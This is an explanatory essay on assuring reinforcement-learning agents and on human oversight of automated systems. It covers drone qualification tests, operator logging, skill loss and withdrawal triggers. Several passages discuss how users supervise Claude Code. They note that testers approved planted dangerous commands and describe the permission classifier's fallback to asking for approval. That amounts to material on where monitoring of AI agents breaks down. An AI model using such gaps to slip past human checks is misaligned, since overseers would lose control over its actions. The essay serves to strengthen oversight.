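Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have no separate parts for engineers to inspect. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, propose seven steps for qualifying such an agent:

1. Write the requirements.
2. Choose the algorithm and build the simulation.
3. Define the rewards, costs and safety requirements.
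4. Train the agent.
5. Evaluate the trained agent.
6. Compare the candidates and qualify one.
7. Integrate it and put it into use, which will generate new requirements.

The process adapts a hazard analysis method in which analysts consider how a control action could be unsafe. An agent may fail to act, act in the wrong context, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. Because a learned agent goes straight from sensor data to actions, analysts first divide its task into subtasks by hand and identify how each could go wrong in these ways. They then disturb the simulation, for example by hiding information, adding noise or delaying the agent's inputs, to see which of these dangers occur.

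Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated this on a drone that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The drone succeeded in 100% of runs under normal conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised its success rate in heavy wind to 95%.

The improvement shows the value of testing beyond normal conditions, where the agent looked perfect. But a 95% success rate still means one failed run in 20, which is far too many for a hard limit. The slides also do not give the number of runs, which affects how precise the figure is. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 75%. After such retraining, the company would have to repeat the tests in calm air and with the new obstacle. Where retraining is not enough, engineers can restrict the agent, for example by forbidding flights in heavy wind.

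A system that passes these tests still needs an argument for why it is safe as a whole. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for building that argument.

Erin Lanus proposed at the workshop that the schedule of tests, whether one-time, periodic or continuous, should follow how often a model changes.

### What to log, and how to read it

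The company's log of what operators accept and override in service should also record whether the protective layer intervened, how long the operator spent checking, and the conditions on each segment, which reveal drift. At the workshop, Philip DiBona of Lockheed Martin described monitors that track both a model's performance and the assumptions about its environment, so that engineers can see a change before it causes failures.

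These numbers mean little unless the planner's reliability is also known. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which would be sensible if 97% of the commands were safe and users refused the rest. The evidence that users often approve without looking comes from the planted commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

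Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the figures do not establish it. Someone who no longer approves each action can only intervene by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if attention fell. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent disappointing may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users do not intervene.

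Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may therefore reflect a better agent, and more may reflect a more attentive user or a worse agent. To tell these explanations apart, the company has to check whether operators intervene on the segments that need it.

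| Pattern that may signal over-reliance | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept as often in gusts as in calm air | A new version is better in gusts | Compare with that version's record |
| Checking time falls steadily | Operators read the display faster | Plant failures in a simulator session |
| Overrides become rare | The planner has improved | Review a random sample of accepted segments |
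| The layer stops more routes that operators had accepted | Rougher weather causes more false interventions | Count genuine and false interventions separately |

The way a system asks for approval also affects how carefully people answer. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Users probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but the gap suggests that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

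### Loss of skill

Logs of assisted work cannot show whether operators could still do the job alone. The best-known evidence of skill loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system.

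The share of these unassisted procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study did not assign procedures to AI at random, and it covered only three months on each side, in one country. Detection may have fallen because of the season, a longer trend or a change in the patients. For example, if doctors began using the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would drop without any loss of skill. The study was also the only direct evidence of skill loss that the review found. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, also describes the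 evidence as scarce. The result justifies measuring skill elsewhere, but other employers cannot use it to predict how much loss to expect.

A loss of this size would matter to the drone company. Suppose the share of gusty segments that operators replan well fell from 100% to 94%. Replanning would then carry an average penalty of 2.2 units, and the company's average penalty per segment would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. The company would do no better with the planner than with an operator who had kept the skill and replanned every segment.

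Operators get regular practice under the present policy because they replan a third of all segments. If a better planner also handled gusty conditions, they would practice less and the danger would grow. The company should then schedule some segments for planning by hand and record how many are good.

### When to withdraw the component

The company should decide what triggers withdrawal before it releases a version. Afterwards, people with a deadline will find reasons to keep flying.

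| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The drone breaches the distance limit, or the layer fails to act when it should | Ground every drone with the same layer |
| Eight or more bad segments in one operator's week of calm air | Restore the last approved planner |
| Operators accept many segments in gusts, where they should replan | Disable the planner in gusts until they have retrained |
| Conditions fall outside those the company has tested | Return to base, or replan by hand if the layer's assumptions still hold |

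The threshold of eight is calculated from the roughly 167 calm segments that one operator flies each week. If the planner is still right 98% of the time, eight or more will be bad in about one week in 50. If its reliability has fallen to 95%, the point at which accepting stops being worthwhile, the trigger will fire in about 60% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch the decline sooner but withdraw good planners more often. Pooling results from several operators would catch the decline sooner and withdraw fewer good planners.

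Withdrawing an automated component also makes sense only if whatever replaces it does better. When its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Three blocks in a row may make the user more alert, but the typical tester in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command. The drone company should test operators on a full shift without the planner, including in gusty conditions, before it names hand planning as its fallback.
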